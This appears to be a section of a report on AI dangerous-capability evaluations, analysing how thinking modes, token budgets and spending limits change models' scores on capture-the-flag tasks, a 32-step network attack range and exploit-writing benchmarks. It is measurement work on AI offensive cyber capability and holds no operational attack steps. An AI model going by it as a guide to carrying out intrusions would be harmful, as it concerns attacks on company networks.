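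Agents can also reason through their actions. A model with thinking off can try an input, read the program's response and adjust the input. Over 100 iterations, it can find by trial and error much of what a thinking model would work out in advance. OpenHands also includes a tool that prompts the model to write down its thoughts about its progress. Turning thinking off therefore reduces an agent's private reasoning before each action, but the agent can still reason over the whole run. This may be why thinking added only 3 to 10 points in the web attacks that Deng and colleagues tested.

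If this explanation is right, thinking should matter more when a model has fewer actions or gets less useful feedback. But a tight limit on actions can make extra thinking harmful. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary computer use, compared low and high reasoning effort in ten models that could take at most 20 steps. High effort improved five models, left four unchanged and harmed one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose score fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because repetitive reasoning used up its steps.

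Models also differ in how well they use their thinking. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive visual puzzles at medium effort, and those that thought more tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.75). GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, used 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32% of the puzzles. Weaker models may think longer because they find the tasks harder, so the correlation doesn't show that thinking hurts. Raising the effort of four models helped only some of them.

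#### Small open models

The clearest results on CTFs come from Alibaba's Qwen family. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared two Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, and also compared a reasoning model with an ordinary model built on the same base:

| Comparison | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 5.0 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) and QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 2.5 | 10.0 |

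The smaller Qwen3 model, with 8 billion parameters, showed no discernible ability with thinking off and scored 5.0 with it on.

QwQ and Qwen2.5 share a base model, so comparing them shows the combined effect of reasoning training and additional thinking. OpenAI's published scores don't allow this comparison. QwQ scored four times as high as Qwen2.5 on CTFs, which is evidence that reasoning training improves CTF scores.

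However, the evidence is weak. All the scores are multiples of 2.5, which would fit a set of 40 tasks. In that case, QwQ solved four tasks and Qwen2.5 solved one, and the larger Qwen3 model solved five more with thinking than without. Even if that model still solved every task it had solved without thinking, five changes in the same direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

These agents usually either found the right path at once or failed. After an error, they tended to repeat the same approach or abandon it completely. Thinking seems to have improved these models' plans more than their ability to recover from bad ones. This fits poorly with the explanation that longer reasoning produced the gain by helping models notice and repair their mistakes, though the arithmetic of long attacks shows that such repair would be valuable.

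### Laboratory questions

Written laboratory questions would be a good test of thinking, because a model with thinking off can't compensate through trial and error. An evaluator could ask a model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same troubleshooting questions with thinking on and off, with a fixed limit on the length of the final answer.

There is much less evidence of this kind for laboratory work than for cyber tasks. A developer that wants to know the worst case has little reason to publish results for the weaker setting. *CT0* (2026) notes that Anthropic reports its results on Cybench, a set of about 40 CTFs from professional competitions, with extended thinking on. Readers can't calculate the effect of thinking from results in only one setting.

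Test results from medicine are a partial substitute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six reasoning models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than evaluators normally allow. One test was HealthBench, in which a language model marks written answers to medical questions against criteria from physicians. Its format resembles that of AISI's troubleshooting tests.

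AISI, where several of the researchers work, reports that all six models stopped improving on HealthBench within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or missing. Models get no feedback when they answer written laboratory questions.

A first period of thinking could still help a lot with such questions. McFadyen and colleagues kept reasoning effort high throughout, so their experiment shows only that models gained little from continuing after they had already thought at length.

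The models did improve with a larger token budget on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. But feedback also made a large difference. In one condition, the experimenters told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again until it succeeded or ran out of tokens.

### What a larger token budget buys

A thinking mode changes how much a model reasons before each action. Evaluators can also vary how long the model may keep working. AISI sets this limit as a token budget, which covers everything the model reads and writes during an attempt.

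Most of a large token budget goes to things other than thinking. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call. If every call also includes 100,000 tokens of earlier work, thinking makes up at most about 14% of the total, and a budget of 50 million tokens covers at least 430 calls. A larger budget therefore mainly allows more actions, more results to read and more chances to recover from mistakes.

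AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes what happened when it and the security company Irregular raised their limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both also used compaction. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens T:

success rate = a + b log₂ T

Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, b. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average under the 50-million-token limit, so each would cost about $250 if costs rose in proportion.

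Models solved an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Until November 2025, larger budgets had rarely helped much, because models lost track of their progress or failed to recover from errors.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that every model from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Mythos Preview had the same limit of 2.5 million tokens on AISI's easier CTF tasks. Larger budgets are therefore a poor explanation for most of the rise in these scores between 2024 and 2025. Newer models may still have used more of that allowance, since an older model that stopped early would have left most of its tokens unused.

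The token limit matters more for the hardest tasks. AISI's chart of expert-level results covers models released since August 2025, which were given up to 50 million tokens. Mythos Preview's 73% success rate on those tasks is therefore not directly comparable with AISI's earlier scores under the smaller limit.

#### Separating the budget from the model

AISI's later estimates make it possible to compare the effect of a larger budget with that of a better model. The table gives time horizons at 80% success:

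| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent leading model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

The frontier model's time horizon is 3 times the recent model's with the smaller budget and 3.5 times with the larger one. Raising the budget multiplies the time horizon by 6 for the recent model and by 7 for the frontier model. Budget and model therefore both matter, and their effects are nearly independent when measured as ratios. They interact strongly when measured in hours, since the frontier model's lead grows from 80 minutes with the smaller budget to 10 hours with the larger one.

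The budget's effect looks larger here because the number of tokens increased 20-fold. Across more generations, the models' improvement under a fixed limit is much greater. AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In spring 2026, with the same limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Each of these tasks takes an expert at least eight hours.

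These models all had reasoning training, so AISI's results don't show how much an ordinary model would gain from a larger budget. To find out, AISI would have to give 50 million tokens to an ordinary model and a reasoning model from the same generation. If only the reasoning model kept improving, reasoning training would explain part of the gain from the larger budget.

### Attacks with many steps

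Progress on cyber ranges came later than progress on CTFs. In AISI's 2025 range, models rarely succeeded at the second and third of nine flags. AISI tested each of these flags in isolation, so a mistake at one could not affect the next. Small errors adding up across the whole attack therefore can't fully explain the failures, and the models must have struggled with these stages themselves.

The large improvement came in 2026 on a different range, The Last Ones, which is a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32 in at least one attempt.

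Both models had ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so a larger budget can't explain the difference between them. A large budget was still necessary to finish the attack, though not sufficient, since AISI reports that no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Mythos Preview's higher average comes mostly from three attempts in which it finished all 32 steps. In the other seven, it averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average. This pattern suggests that the second half of the attack contains a difficult stretch that Mythos Preview sometimes got through. The pattern would be less likely if the model had only become a little more reliable at every step.

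GPT-5.5 later finished the range in three of ten attempts, so the improvement was not limited to one company. Opus 4.6 was already a reasoning model, so Mythos Preview's lead over it must come from something else, such as more reinforcement learning or a better base model.

The range is also easier to attack than a real network. The model starts with access to the network, no one defends it, and actions that would set off an alarm carry no penalty. On a defended network, a model that needs tens of millions of tokens of trial and error might be caught long before it finished.

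### More time to write exploits

Models given the same time limit differ in how well they can use it, and a test of exploitation shows this most clearly. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 real vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers the flaw. The agent had to turn that input into an attack that runs unauthorized code. With standard defences turned off and a limit of two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15.

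The experimenters then extended the limit to six hours for the two Anthropic models. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first 30 minutes and made almost no progress after that. The extra time did almost nothing to close its gap with Mythos Preview, which was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Mythos Preview received some additional instructions, so the comparison is not perfectly equal.

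A model's decision to stop can affect its score as much as the limit it is given. Claude Opus 4.7 was newer than Opus 4.6 but succeeded on only seven tasks. It worked for an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, and often gave up after deciding that a flaw was impossible to exploit. Like o4-mini on CyberGym, it left much of its allowance unused. Training that changes when a model gives up can therefore raise or lower its score without changing its technical skill.

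### What extra spending buys

Evaluators can also set the limit in dollars, which makes it easier to compare models with different prices per token. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on 39 Cybench challenges, running each challenge three times. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10.

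Kassianik and colleagues calculated both scores from the same runs. They ran the model with the higher limit, then calculated the score for the lower limit by counting attempts that cost more than $0.80 as failures. Random variation between runs therefore can't explain the difference. The model had no information about its budget, so it could not have adapted its strategy to the limit.

According to the study, the higher limit raised the total cost from $30.43 to $48.88 and added about four solved challenges. That is roughly $4.60 for each additional challenge, compared with an average of $1.03 per solved challenge under the lower limit. One would expect this if cheap attempts solve the easy tasks first and the rest of the money goes to the hard ones.

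Using a better model helped more than spending more. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the challenges under the $2.10 limit, and most of its successes cost less than $0.80. It made about 21 tool calls per challenge, compared with 145 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's additional calls made up for only part of the difference in ability.

The same agents gained much less from extra spending on a defensive test, in which they searched security logs to work out what an intruder had done. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%. GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% at its default setting and 81.4% at high reasoning effort. Kassianik and colleagues attribute success on this test mainly to careful searching and choice of tools.
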